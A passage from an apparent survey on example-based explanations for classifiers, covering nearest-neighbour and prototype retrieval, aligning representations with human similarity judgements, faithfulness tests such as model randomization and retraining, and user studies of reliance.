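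The results were much worse away from class boundaries. When the three images came from broadly different categories, the classifier ViT-B agreed with the majority only 36.1% of the time, compared with 61.9% for individual people and 33.3% for guessing. On fine distinctions within a category, ViT-B reached 46.0% and individual people 65.9%. ViT-B placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background, so a search for a lizard's neighbours could easily return a plant.

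Models designed to explain their predictions by resemblance also have this problem. ProtoPNet classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with prototypes, each of which is the representation of a patch from a training image. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that people can interpret ProtoPNet only if two patches look similar to the network exactly when they look similar to a person. They changed the pixels of bird photographs by amounts too small to see. The network still predicted the right species, but it matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach.

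For 99.5% of 200 photographs, this kind of attack on one version of ProtoPNet moved at least one of the five best-matching prototypes to an arbitrary place. Training the network to resist such changes reduced the figure to 34%, but also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8% to 56.3%. Hoffmann and colleagues designed the changes to cause the fault, so the experiment shows that such mismatches are possible but not how often they occur naturally.

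### Training on people's judgements

A developer can add human similarity to what the network learns. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, showed crowdworkers a reference image and two candidates, and asked which candidate looked more like the reference. Each answer is a triplet, made up of the reference r, the chosen candidate p and the rejected candidate n. They trained a network, ResNet-18, to minimise

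λ × classification loss + (1 − λ) × Σ max(d(r, p) − d(r, n) + 1, 0),

where d is the straight-line distance between two representations and the sum runs over the triplets. If p is at distance 2 from the reference and n is at 2.5, the triplet adds 0.5 to the sum. It adds nothing once n is at least 1 farther away than p. With λ = 1 this is ordinary training, and with λ = 0 the network learns only the judgements and cannot predict labels. Liu and colleagues used λ = 0.5.

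They collected 4,000 judgements on 200 photographs of butterflies and moths, and 2,000 on a set of 3,166 chest X-rays, half of which showed pneumonia. In 15.8% of the butterfly and moth judgements and 20.7% of the X-ray judgements, the worker chose a candidate from the wrong class over one from the reference's own class. If the candidates came evenly from both classes, only about half of the triplets offered a choice between classes, so workers chose the wrong class in roughly 32% and 41% of those triplets, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The similarity that people without medical training see between two X-rays is therefore a poor guide to whether the X-rays share a diagnosis.

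Liu and colleagues also trained versions without these contradictory triplets, and used one of them in the butterfly study. The remaining triplets might only repeat the information in the labels. They tested this on drawings of two fictional insect species, using a simulated person who saw one example from each species and always chose the more similar one. With ordinary representations, this person chose the right species 89.7% of the time. Training on triplets derived from the labels alone lowered this to 72.3%. Training on triplets whose two candidates belonged to the same species raised it to 96.0%, and since these triplets could not reveal the label, the benefit came from the similarity judgements.

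In the simulation, aligning the representations made little difference when the simulated person looked only at tail length and texture, which had nothing to do with the species. The score was 75.9% with aligned representations and 75.3% with ordinary ones.

In the main experiment, crowdworkers saw a test image with two training images, one from each class, and had to choose the class of the test image. They did not see the model's prediction. The percentages of correct answers were:

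| Training images shown | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest in each class, aligned representations | 95.3 | 79.1 |
| Nearest in each class, ordinary representations | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| Random from each class | 77.5 | 65.9 |

With butterflies and moths, the ordinary network's neighbours were significantly worse than random images, although the network classified 97.5% of the photographs correctly. On the X-rays, they were no better than random. An accurate model can therefore supply examples that leave people worse off than random ones would. The butterfly test set had only 40 photographs, so the size of the effect may differ on other images.

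### Two measurements that disagree

Liu and colleagues also measured plausibility directly. They showed workers the nearest training image in the predicted class according to each network, and asked which was closer to the test image. Workers chose the aligned network's image 53.2% of the time with butterflies and moths, which is barely significant, and 51.6% with X-rays, which is not significant. Preferences were almost evenly split despite the 35-point gap in correct answers.

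One possible reason is that the direct comparison left out the image from the other class. Suppose people rate each retrieved image's similarity to a test butterfly from 0 to 10. The ordinary network retrieves a butterfly rated 6 and a moth rated 7, while the aligned network retrieves a butterfly rated 6.1 and a moth rated 3. People would hardly prefer one butterfly to the other, but only the aligned network's pair would lead them to classify the test image correctly.

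However, Liu and colleagues' own simulation does not support this account. They used a network trained only on the human judgements as a stand-in for a person. By this network's measure, the aligned network's image from the other class was closer to the test image than the ordinary network's was in 97.5% of cases, which should have made the choice harder. Either the stand-in network's measure of similarity differs from people's, or people do more than pick the more similar image.

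A preference between two examples and the share of correct answers measure different things. The preference is relative, so both examples may be good or both absurd. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* raises the question of how similar a case must be to serve as an explanation, which a direct comparison cannot settle. The share of correct answers depends on whether the pair of examples makes the label visible. Random images achieved 77.5%, although they were not chosen for resemblance. To measure plausibility, a developer could show people one example at a time and ask whether it is an acceptable reason for the label. A yes-or-no question also avoids fine-grained ratings, which *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues are unreliable because people differ widely when they put numbers on vague concepts.

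Automatic scores cost less than any of these studies, and recent work still relies on them. In *Engram Memory Network*, Kim and Ha (2026) present an image classifier that retrieves training images as prototypes while it predicts. They report 17% better visual similarity than an earlier prototype model and about twice as many matches on hidden subclasses, which the identical subclass test also uses as a stand-in for human judgement. They measured visual similarity with LPIPS and DISTS, two formulas meant to approximate human perception. On Liu and colleagues' butterfly and moth triplets, LPIPS agreed with people only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 63% for the ordinary classifier's representations. It is therefore still unclear whether people would find the new prototypes more similar. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026)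 compared standard scores for counterfactual explanations with users' ratings on three datasets and found generally weak correlations that varied strongly between datasets.

### Whose similarity, and in what context

Collecting judgements for every new task is expensive. Muttenthaler and colleagues' method, AligNet, avoids most of this cost. They first adjust a large image model to predict people's odd-one-out choices on an existing dataset. They then use it to label many new triplets, and fine-tune other models on those labels. Afterwards, all the models agreed with the majority of people on 66% to 69% of the sets from broadly different categories, and lizards moved closer to other animals. The models also classified images more accurately from a single labelled example per class in 32 of 40 tests. Aligning a model with people therefore does not have to make it less accurate, but these experiments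 did not test the models' neighbours as explanations.

A fixed representation can't fully match people's similarity judgments, because those judgments depend on context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Without context, their model picks the dog as the odd one out, since the other two are vehicles. People who see the same three images with a picture of a deer as context pick the canoe. Born and colleagues trained a network to turn the context image into a matrix that reweights the directions of the representation. This improved the prediction of people's choices by up to 15%, and it helped even with models already aligned using AligNet.

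The predicted label could serve as the context in an explanation. If a model labels the cart "vehicle", the canoe is a better example than the dog. If it labels the cart "contains an animal", the dog is better. A distance that ranks the training images in the same order for both labels will give a poor example for one of them.

People also differ from one another. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their X-ray judgements, which came from crowdworkers, may reflect superficial features. An expert may be harder to satisfy. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), one radiologist reviewed a ProtoPNet's prototypes for benign and malignant cases. She considered about 88% of the malignant prototypes good but only 50% of the benign ones acceptable. The interface in *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lets each user mark prototypes that mix several concepts and split them into groups that make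 sense to that user.

### Justification and persuasion

An easier way to get plausible examples is to leave the classifier unchanged and search with a second model trained only to imitate human similarity judgments. Liu and colleagues call the result persuasion rather than justification. The examples look convincing, but they come from a representation the classifier never used.

Liu and colleagues avoid this by computing the label and the neighbours from a single representation. A single representation is necessary for a justification but may not be sufficient. Suppose a network represents each image by two numbers, where the first determines the label and the second records what people notice. The input is (1, 5), and there are two training butterflies at (1, 1) and (3, 5). The first has exactly the same label scores as the input but is at distance 4. The second is the nearest neighbour,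 at distance 2, because it matches the input in what people notice, which does not affect the label. A network trained on both losses could satisfy them in separate directions like these. People would then find its examples persuasive in the same sense as those of a second model, even though they come from the classifier's own representation.

The choice of examples can also persuade people. Liu and colleagues showed people the nearest image from the predicted class and the farthest image from the other class. With aligned representations, people gave the right answer 97.8% of the time for butterflies and moths and 90.0% for X-rays, more than with the nearest image from each class. But when the model is wrong, this display makes the wrong label look obvious and the right one implausible. Liu and colleagues used it only to evaluate the representations and do not recommend it in practice. *HIVE*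 (2021), a study with nearly 1,000 participants, found that visual explanations increased people's trust even in incorrect predictions.

### When the implausible neighbour is the right one

Sometimes a neighbour looks wrong because the model is wrong, as with the toxicity classifier that matched a harmless comment to swear words because of the letters "ck". In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on 1,666 sentence pairs to tell whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, the first sentence says that a man jumps into the air, and the second says that his feet are not touching the ground. The second follows from the first, but BERT predicted a contradiction.

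The four nearest training pairs were about boxers, a woman with a bottle, a woman with dogs and a woman running. None of them is a sensible reason for the prediction, but all four mention the colour purple, most name other colours too, and all have the label "contradiction". BERT had apparently learned to associate colour words with contradiction. Four neighbours of one error are weak evidence for this, since colours are common in descriptions of photographs. Rajani and colleagues therefore checked the idea with LIME, which changes the words of an input and estimates how much each one affects the prediction. LIME also gave the colour words a high weight.

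The model got this pair right after training on a larger set of 8,330 pairs, which included sentences that crowdworkers had minimally edited to change the correct label. But the neighbours of another error now suggested a problem with the word "not". The word appeared in about 60% of the larger set, compared with 37% of the original one, and BERT had begun to associate it with contradiction. Accuracy fell by 10% on pairs that contained a negation and whose second sentence followed from the first. A search designed to return plausible sentences would probably have missed both faults.

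Neighbours can also reveal labelling errors in the training data. Rajani and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of the 1,666 pairs. For each input in a separate set, they compared BERT's prediction with the label of the nearest training pair, and flagged that pair if the two differed. On average, 84% of the flagged pairs were mislabelled, and the method found 73% of all mislabelled pairs. Finding as many by checking training pairs in order of loss, highest first, would have meant going through about 65% of the data. The method works only if the search covers training pairs with any label, not just the predicted one.

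A plausible example is no evidence that the model is sound. Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on bird photographs after applying strong JPEG compression to the images of 100 of the 200 species, which left faint traces that people barely notice. One version classified 80.2% of test photographs correctly when the same species were compressed, but only 44.8% when none were. If accuracy on the other 100 species stayed near 80%, it must have fallen to about 9% on the species that had been compressed in training. Yet the prototypes looked convincing, matching each part of a bird to a similar part of another bird, and did not show that the network depended on the compression. Compressing photographs of every species at random during training largely removed the problem, with 74.7% accuracy on the partly compressed test set and 76.3% on the uncompressed one.

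In other cases the shortcut is visible. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of models that use prototypes of image parts, describes a skin lesion classifier with prototypes that showed coloured patches, which appeared only beside benign lesions in the training images. No doctor would accept a coloured patch as a reason for calling a lesion benign, but such a prototype is probably the most useful one in the model to a developer, because it reveals the shortcut.

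Developers can let users remove prototypes that make no sense to them, but Elhadri and colleagues warn that this can lower accuracy if the model has learned features that differ from human intuition. An odd example may therefore indicate either a shortcut or a real regularity that people have overlooked. Developers cannot tell which it is by looking at the example. They can tell by testing the model on data without the suspected feature, as with the uncompressed birds, and if accuracy collapses, the feature was a shortcut.

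Until a developer has run such tests, there is a good case for leaving the neighbours unchanged. Making them more plausible is worthwhile when the change also affects the predictions, as it does when the model is trained on more varied data or on people's judgements. Changing only the search leaves the model's fault in place and makes it harder to see. However, Muttenthaler and colleagues note that human judgement has its own flaws, so matching it perfectly may not be desirable. With Liu and colleagues' X-rays, adding the crowdworkers' judgements to the training of a network with 50-number representations lowered the network's own accuracy from 97.3% to 95.4%.

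## Testing whether the retrieved examples account for the prediction

People may find a training example convincing as an explanation even if it had nothing to do with the prediction. To check whether it did, a developer has to examine the model's computation, or change the training data and see whether the prediction changes. The check is easiest for models that predict by comparing the input with training examples, because a program can list the examples used in the comparison.

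### How much of the decision the examples cover

Su and colleagues measure faithfulness in such models by completeness. If a model uses n training examples for a prediction and a developer shows m of them, the explanation is complete only when m equals n. When n is large, a complete explanation is too long to read, so any explanation short enough to read omits some of the examples used. The developer can reduce n until every example fits on the screen, but this may make the model less accurate.

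The wrapper boxes vote among the nearest neighbours in a trained network's representations. Early trials with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 neighbours gave similar accuracy, and Su and colleagues settled on five.

A developer who shows only some of the examples used in the vote has to choose which ones. Suppose the five sentences nearest to a film review are labeled, from closest to farthest, negative, negative, positive, positive and positive. The majority is positive, but showing only the two closest sentences would contradict it. Su and colleagues suggest showing the nearest examples whose majority label matches the prediction. This makes the display consistent with the prediction, but it can hide the negative labels of the two closest sentences. Adding the three-to-two tally would at least show the user that the vote was close.

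Even showing all five sentences explains only the vote. Which five are nearest also depends on how far away all the others are, and the distances depend on a representation that the network learned from the whole training set. The user also has to work out what makes the five similar to the input. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) discusses a classifier that labels a handwritten digit a 4 because its single nearest neighbour is a 4. That neighbour is the complete explanation, but with high-dimensional data it may still be too complex for a person to interpret. The paper adds explanations in terms of input features, such as a set of pixels that is enough to determine the prediction.

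### Ten examples out of 204,585

In the dependency parser of Ouchi and colleagues, n is the size of the whole training set. To score a possible head for a word, the parser adds up the similarities between the resulting edge and all 204,585 correct edges in its English training data. If these similarities were cosines with an average of 0.1, for example, they would add up to about 20,459. Ten perfect matches, with a cosine of 1 each, would contribute 10 of that, or 0.05%. The average of 0.1 is an assumption, but ten edges could contribute more than 1% of the total only if the average were below 0.005.

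A short list of ten training edges could account for the whole margin between two candidate heads' scores only if the candidates were almost tied. This margin arguably matters more than the total score, because the parser only has to rank one head above another. Cosines run from −1 to 1, so a single training edge can add at most 2 to the margin, and ten edges at most 20. Spread over 204,585 edges, a margin of 20 is a difference of about 0.0001 in average similarity.

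Neighbourhood models exponentiate each similarity before adding, which gives close matches more weight. How much more depends on the multiplier the model first applies to the cosines. For example, if ten training examples have a cosine of 1 and all the others have 0.1, the ten supply 0.01% of the total weight with a multiplier of 1, 28% with a multiplier of 10, and 99.97% with a multiplier of 20. A developer can calculate this share for each prediction and show it beside the examples, so that users know how much of the prediction those examples account for.

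The parser also stays about as accurate when it uses one random training sentence at test time instead of the full training set. Ouchi and colleagues tested this on four kinds of web text, and the share of heads found changed by at most 0.1 points on each. They saw the same tendency in their other comparison parsers.

They attribute this to training, which has placed correct edges close together and far from incorrect ones, so a few correct edges can stand in for all the rest. This is a strength of the representation, but it makes it hard to call any particular edge the reason for a prediction. The edge shown to the user resembles the input as correct edges generally do, and a different random sentence would have supported the choice about equally well. The two versions could still have made different errors despite their equal accuracy, and comparing their choices word by word would show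 whether they did.

### Whether the nearest neighbour agrees with the network

Post-hoc neighbours are not used to compute the prediction, so completeness does not apply to them. A developer can instead check whether their labels match the network's prediction. In *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) did this for 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using cosine similarity to find the nearest training image at several layers. At the first layer they tested, the labels matched for 96.2% of the MNIST images and 32.8% of the CIFAR-10 images. At the last layer, the figures were 99.8% and 88.1%.

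Yadav and Chaudhuri conclude that a nearest-neighbour search in the last layer best approximates the network's decisions. Even in that layer, the nearest neighbour's label differed from the predicted label for about one in eight CIFAR-10 images.

High agreement is weak evidence that the neighbours account for the predictions, because any two accurate classifiers agree on most inputs. If each classifies 99% of the digits correctly, they must agree on at least 98%. Agreement on the network's errors would be more informative, because a neighbour whose label matches the network's wrong prediction is harder to explain by general accuracy. However, the overall percentage combines these errors with the correct predictions.

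Label agreement is the same count as the identical class test, which measures plausibility. Restricting the search to training examples with the predicted label would therefore give a perfect score without making the retrieved examples any more responsible for the prediction.

### Comparison with a network that has learned nothing

For faithfulness, Hanawa and colleagues used the model randomization test, which Adebayo and colleagues had introduced in 2018 for explanations that highlight parts of an image. It checks whether a similarity measure depends on what the network has learned:

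1. Score every training example against a test input, using the trained network.
2. Do the same with a network of the same design whose weights are random.
3. Rank the examples by each set of scores and calculate the rank correlation.

With N training examples, the rank correlation is 1 − 6 Σd² / (N(N² − 1)), where d is the difference between an example's ranks under the trained and random networks. Suppose the trained network ranks five examples 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. If the random network ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the correlation is 0.8, so training has made little difference to the explanation. If it ranks them 4, 1, 5, 2, 3, the correlation is −0.1. A measure passes if the correlation is close to zero.

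All five gradient measures passed. The results for the others were:

| Vector | Distance | Cosine | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | failed | failed | failed |
| Last hidden layer | passed | passed | failed |
| All hidden layers | failed | failed | failed |

The raw-input measures have a correlation of exactly 1 because they never use the network. The hidden-layer measures that failed did so because of MNIST and the Vehicle measurements, where Hanawa and colleagues found correlations above 0.7. On CIFAR-10 and AGNews, the correlations were near zero. The high correlations probably occur because a layer with random weights preserves much of the geometry of its inputs, so two digits with similar pixels still get similar vectors. Early layers of a trained network may do much the same.

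Passing the test is only a minimal requirement. The Fisher kernel passed, although it was barely better than chance at finding an example of the right class. A measure that ranked the training examples by some arbitrary function of the weights would pass too. Gradient measures also use the label that the model predicts, and a random network's labels are close to arbitrary, so part of the change in ranking may come from the label alone. The correlation covers thousands of examples, but a user sees only the top few, so a developer should also check how many of those stay the same when the weights are random.

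### Removing the neighbours and training again

A measure can pass both tests even if the prediction would have been the same without the examples it retrieves. Yadav and Chaudhuri tested this directly. They took 500 test images from each dataset, removed each image's k nearest neighbours from the training set, and trained a new network from scratch. They then checked whether the image's predicted label had changed. For comparison, they did the same with the k images that had the highest estimated influence, using 100 test images. The percentages of labels that changed were:

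| Images removed (k) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nearest | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| MNIST, influential | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, nearest | 21.2 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 23.4 | 19.5 |
| CIFAR-10, influential | 23 | 19 | 22 | 19 | 21 |

On MNIST, removing nearest neighbours changes the predictions for three to five images out of 500. On CIFAR-10, removing one neighbour seems to change a fifth of the predictions, and removing 20 changes no more than that. A fifth would be a surprisingly large effect for one image among 50,000.

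The loss on the test images is equally hard to reconcile with a real effect. If the neighbours had supported the correct label, removing them should have raised the loss. On CIFAR-10, the average loss fell for every value of k, and only 30% to 33% of the images had a loss at least as high as before. Yadav and Chaudhuri compared all the new networks with the same original network, so one unlucky original training run could have produced this pattern.

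Interpreting the 21% requires knowing how many labels change after retraining on exactly the same data. Yadav and Chaudhuri report no such control, but the number is unlikely to be small. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found that image networks from repeated training runs on unchanged data disagreed substantially on CIFAR-10. They disagreed most about images they misclassified, but also about some they classified correctly.

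The comparison with influence functions offers a rough substitute for a control. To save computation, Yadav and Chaudhuri looked for influential images among only 1,000 training images, so they must have missed most of the images that could have mattered. Removing the ones they found still changed about as many labels as removing the nearest neighbours, which suggests that retraining itself caused most of the changes. The control is imperfect because they also froze all the weights except those of the last layer in this part of the experiment. Yadav and Chaudhuri attribute the similar results to the reduced search and call for further investigation.

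### Separating the effect from the noise

Training starts from random weights and processes the data in a random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured how this noise compares with the effect of removing one training example in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*. They used small training sets (150 digits from three MNIST classes and 500 CIFAR-10 photographs), which let them study every pair of a training image and a test image. They trained ten networks with and without each training image, and took five versions of each network from late in training. They used a t-test to check whether the average change in loss differed from zero.

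The test gives a p-value, the probability of a change at least as large as the observed one if removal has no effect on average. Researchers usually look for values below 0.05. When the initial weights varied, the mean p-value was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for the photographs, so noise hid the effect for most pairs. When only the order of the data varied, the mean fell to 0.025 for the digits but was still 0.49 for the photographs. Larger networks were noisier. Replacing the small convolutional network with a vision transformer raised the mean for the digits from 0.025 to 0.79.

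Nguyen and colleagues did find pairs with a stable effect, which were rare but appeared in most of their experiments. They advise trusting influence estimates only for such pairs.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the gradient cosine, which Hanawa and colleagues recommend. When the initial weights varied, its mean p-values were 0.003 and 0.36, so its scores were much more stable than the effects of removal. They call this overconfident. In the digit experiment whose correlations they show in detail, the average scores of the gradient cosine, the gradient dot product and the influence function did not correlate with the average effects of removal. These results give no reason to think that a prediction depended on the example the gradient cosine ranks first, though that example may match the input well.

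Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, put a number on the noise for larger training sets. They trained networks on many random subsets of the data, several times per subset. For each test input, they divided the variance between runs on the same subset by the variance between subsets, after removing the noise from the latter. If this ratio is λ and researchers average R runs per subset, even a perfect method of predicting the results can reach a correlation of only

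1 / √(1 + λ/R).

The table gives their median ratios and the limits that follow from them:

| Network and data | Ratio λ | Limit with 1 run | Limit with 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 (encyclopedia text) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| BERT, QNLI (matching questions with answers) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On CIFAR-10, the noise variance is more than three times the variance from the data, so even a perfect method would look mediocre after one training run per subset. The two text cases are less noisy. Vary and colleagues show that two runs per subset are enough to estimate the noise and correct for it. With this correction, they reproduced the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

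Their subsets differ in many examples at once. The effect of a single example still exists but is much weaker, and *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) reports that the agreement between predictions and retraining drops significantly when each subset leaves out only one example. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes a small network trained on data about concrete, where the predicted and actual effects of removing one example seemed unrelated at first but correlated when the researchers averaged over a very large number of runs.

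Matching the runs reduces the noise at its source. For each of 50 random seeds, *LoRIF* (2026) trained one language model on all the data and 50 more that each lacked one example, 2,550 runs in all. Models with the same seed had the same initial weights and the same batches in the same order, except that the batch with the missing example had seven items instead of eight. *LoRIF* drew the 50 examples at random before calculating any scores, so the results are not limited to the examples that a method ranks highest. Yadav and Chaudhuri's experiment would need a similar design, with the nearest neighbours removed in one run and the same number of random training images of the same class removed in a matched run.

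Researchers also have to decide which effect to measure. Averaging over many runs shows how removing an example affects networks trained this way, but a user wants to know why one particular network gave its answer. *MAGIC* (2025) treats explaining a single network as a separate problem and fixes all the randomness in training, so that only a change in the training data can change the output. *f-INE* (2025) keeps the randomness and defines influence as how easily one can distinguish the outputs of networks trained with an example from those of networks trained without it. An example could determine the output of the network in use and still have no influence by this definition.

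### Why single examples seldom matter

Even with perfect control of the noise, removing a few neighbours may not change the prediction. Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the remaining training data usually contain enough information to replace them, unless the test image is noisy or unusual. If the film-review data contain 50 near-copies of one sentence, removing the 20 nearest leaves 30, so the prediction will probably stay the same even though the 50 together may be the reason for it.

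The removal test shows whether the retrieved examples were necessary for the prediction. If the prediction stays the same without them, they may still have contributed to it along with many others. A natural next step is to keep removing examples until the prediction changes, and to count how many were removed.

### Contesting a decision by removing data

Su and colleagues carried out this search for their wrapper boxes so that someone who objects to a decision could see which training examples to challenge. For a vote among five neighbours, the search ranks all the training examples by distance, removes the nearest one that has the predicted label, and repeats the vote among the five nearest that remain. It continues until the decision changes.

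Suppose the eight sentences nearest to a film review have these labels:

| Sentence, by distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | positive | positive | negative | positive | positive | negative | positive | negative |

Sentences 1 to 5 vote positive by four to one. After the search removes sentence 1, sentence 6 enters the top five and the vote is three to two. After it removes sentence 2, sentence 7 enters and the vote is still three to two. Removing sentence 4 leaves sentences 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8, which vote negative. Three removals are the minimum, but removing any three of the five positive sentences among the first eight would have the same effect, so there are ten equally good answers.

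Su and colleagues compared searches by coverage, the percentage of test inputs for which a search proposed a set of examples to remove, and correctness, the percentage for which removing that set really changed the decision. They also report the median size of the sets that worked. For the decision tree and L-means, they used similar searches, refitting the classifier after each removal. For logistic regression, they used two searches that Jinghan Yang, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace had published in 2023, which estimate the effect of removal in advance. The figures in each cell are coverage, correctness and median size:

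| Classifier | ToxiGen | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Five neighbours | 100% / 100% / 211 | 100% / 100% / 77.5 |
| Decision tree | 12% / 12% / 24 | 3% / 3% / 89 |
| L-means | 100% / 100% / 6,377 | 100% / 100% / 140,523 |
| Logistic regression, faster search | 27% / 27% / 51 | 90% / 0.4% / 76,446.5 |
| Logistic regression, slower search | 27% / 26% / 33 | 90% / 0.1% / 2 |

The five-neighbour vote has perfect scores by design, because a solution always exists: if the search removes every example with the predicted label, another label has to win. The comparison with logistic regression is also somewhat unfair, because both the classifiers and the searches differ. Su and colleagues suspect that the earlier searches, which were designed for two labels, did worse because ToxiGen's labels are imbalanced and e-SNLI has a third label. On film reviews, with two labels, the faster search had a coverage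 and correctness of 64%.

Only five training texts vote on each decision, but the search had to remove a median of 211 texts, about 3% of the training set, to change a ToxiGen decision. As the search removes the original five, others with the same label replace them. Showing those five texts therefore explains the vote completely, even though the decision would usually have been the same without them.

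A person contesting such a decision would have to challenge 211 texts, which is impractical. Su and colleagues note that a large set can also be a sign of robustness, because no small group of texts determines the outcome. Correcting labels may take fewer changes than removing texts. In the film-review example, relabelling sentences 1 and 2 as negative changes the vote. Su and colleagues mention later work on relabelling, which needs few changes when there are two labels but is less certain to work when there are more.

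The search also removes texts only from the vote, so the representations Su and colleagues used still came from a network trained on all of them. If a mislabelled text had taught the network to place certain statements near toxic ones, removing that text from the vote would not undo this. But because the search needs no retraining, it takes less than a second per input for the five-neighbour vote, even on e-SNLI.

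### Why the tests can disagree

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examine a similar conflict among tests for explanations that highlight or score parts of an input. One criterion keeps only the highlighted words and checks whether the model still supports its prediction, while another deletes those words and checks whether support falls. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that faithfulness requires an explanation to be accurate but leaves open what the explanation claims, which comparisons count as evidence, and how to combine those comparisons.

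Their analysis does not cover training examples or tests that retrain the model, but the same problem arises in the film-review vote. An explanation that shows sentences 1, 2 and 3 includes three of the five voters, so it is more complete than one that shows 4, 5 and 7, which includes only two. But removing 4, 5 and 7 changes the decision from positive to negative, and removing 1, 2 and 3 does not. The second explanation is therefore better by the removal test, even though sentence 7 was not one of the five voters.

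Shanklin and colleagues want evaluators to justify their choice by how the explanation will be used. Their main example is the notice that a US lender must send when it refuses credit, which must state the principal reasons. One purpose of the notice is to help applicants correct errors or improve their applications, which favours naming factors that would make a large difference if corrected. But they do not think individual effects can settle the matter. If a model applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so testing one change at a time would show no effect from either. Redundant training examples cause the same problem for the removal test.

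A developer who displays training examples has to decide what to claim in the caption. "These five texts decided the vote" needs a completeness check. "The network represents these texts much as it represents yours" needs a stated similarity measure that passes the randomization test. "Without these texts, the answer would have been different" requires removing the texts and, if they are post-hoc neighbours, also retraining with matched runs.

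## Testing whether the examples help people judge the model

Training examples with a true caption can still lead a user to the wrong decision. The user sees a prediction with a few examples and has to accept or reject the prediction. The examples help if the user then accepts more of the right predictions, rejects more of the wrong ones, or both. Accepting a wrong prediction is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. A display that makes people accept predictions more often reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance, so a test has to count both.

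### Why people judge a prediction by its examples

Hanawa and colleagues expect even users who know little about machine learning to understand similar examples, because people often decide by recalling earlier cases. They cite a 2003 report by Cunningham and colleagues, in which users had more confidence in predictions explained by similar cases than in those explained by the features that contributed to them. The study concerned retrieved examples, but it measured confidence, which is a benefit only when the prediction is right.

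Hanawa and colleagues' expectation that absurd examples drive users away has weaker support. They base it on a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues of how people react to an algorithm's errors, and they did not test whether people react the same way to an odd example beside a correct prediction. If people do, hubs would be especially harmful.

People may also treat a matching example as a quick sign that the prediction is correct. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, describe an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which people identified birds with the help of an AI system. The experiment varied whether the explanations were correct, and examples that disagreed with the system's suggestion were especially deceptive. Casolin and colleagues take this to mean that people may have trusted the suggestion or not based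 on whether the example matched it, instead of checking the suggestion itself. Bird experts were more easily misled by examples that matched a wrong suggestion. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), apparently describing the same experiment, reports that incorrect explanations lowered accuracy most among non-experts. Expertise may therefore help people resist incorrect examples, but not examples that correctly show the wrong species the system suggested.

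Doctors seem to use citations in a similar way. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors assessing skin cases relied more on an AI system's advice when it appeared to have a source, even when the advice was wrong and no source could have supported it. The evidence on how well they resisted wrong advice comes from only 48 decisions. The researchers also rated the apparent support instead of assigning it at random, so something else about those cases may have caused the difference.

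### Neighbours and heat maps

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared nearest examples with heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that mattered most for the prediction. They showed 320 lay people an image, the classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some groups also saw a heat map, some saw three training images, and the rest saw nothing more. The three images were the nearest ones with the predicted label, measured by straight-line distance in the network's last convolutional layer. One task used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 varied categories, and the other used photographs of 120 dog breeds.

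The average percentages of correct answers were:

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Heat map, GradCAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Heat map, Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heat map made without the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three nearest images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the nearest images were significantly better than GradCAM and the heat map made without the classifier, but on dogs they were significantly worse than no explanation. The classifier had mislabelled 300 of the 450 images in each task, so a person who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any group in the dog task.

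Half of the mislabelled images were adversarial, meaning that the researchers had changed their pixels slightly to make the classifier fail. The nearest images misled lay people about adversarial dogs, because they often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, and people accepted the wrong label. They did help people with the classifier's ordinary mistakes. On unaltered dog photographs, weighted to match how often each kind occurs in practice, people who saw the nearest images were right 82.9% of the time. This was better than the other groups and slightly better than the 81.1% achieved by automatically accepting every label above a confidence threshold.

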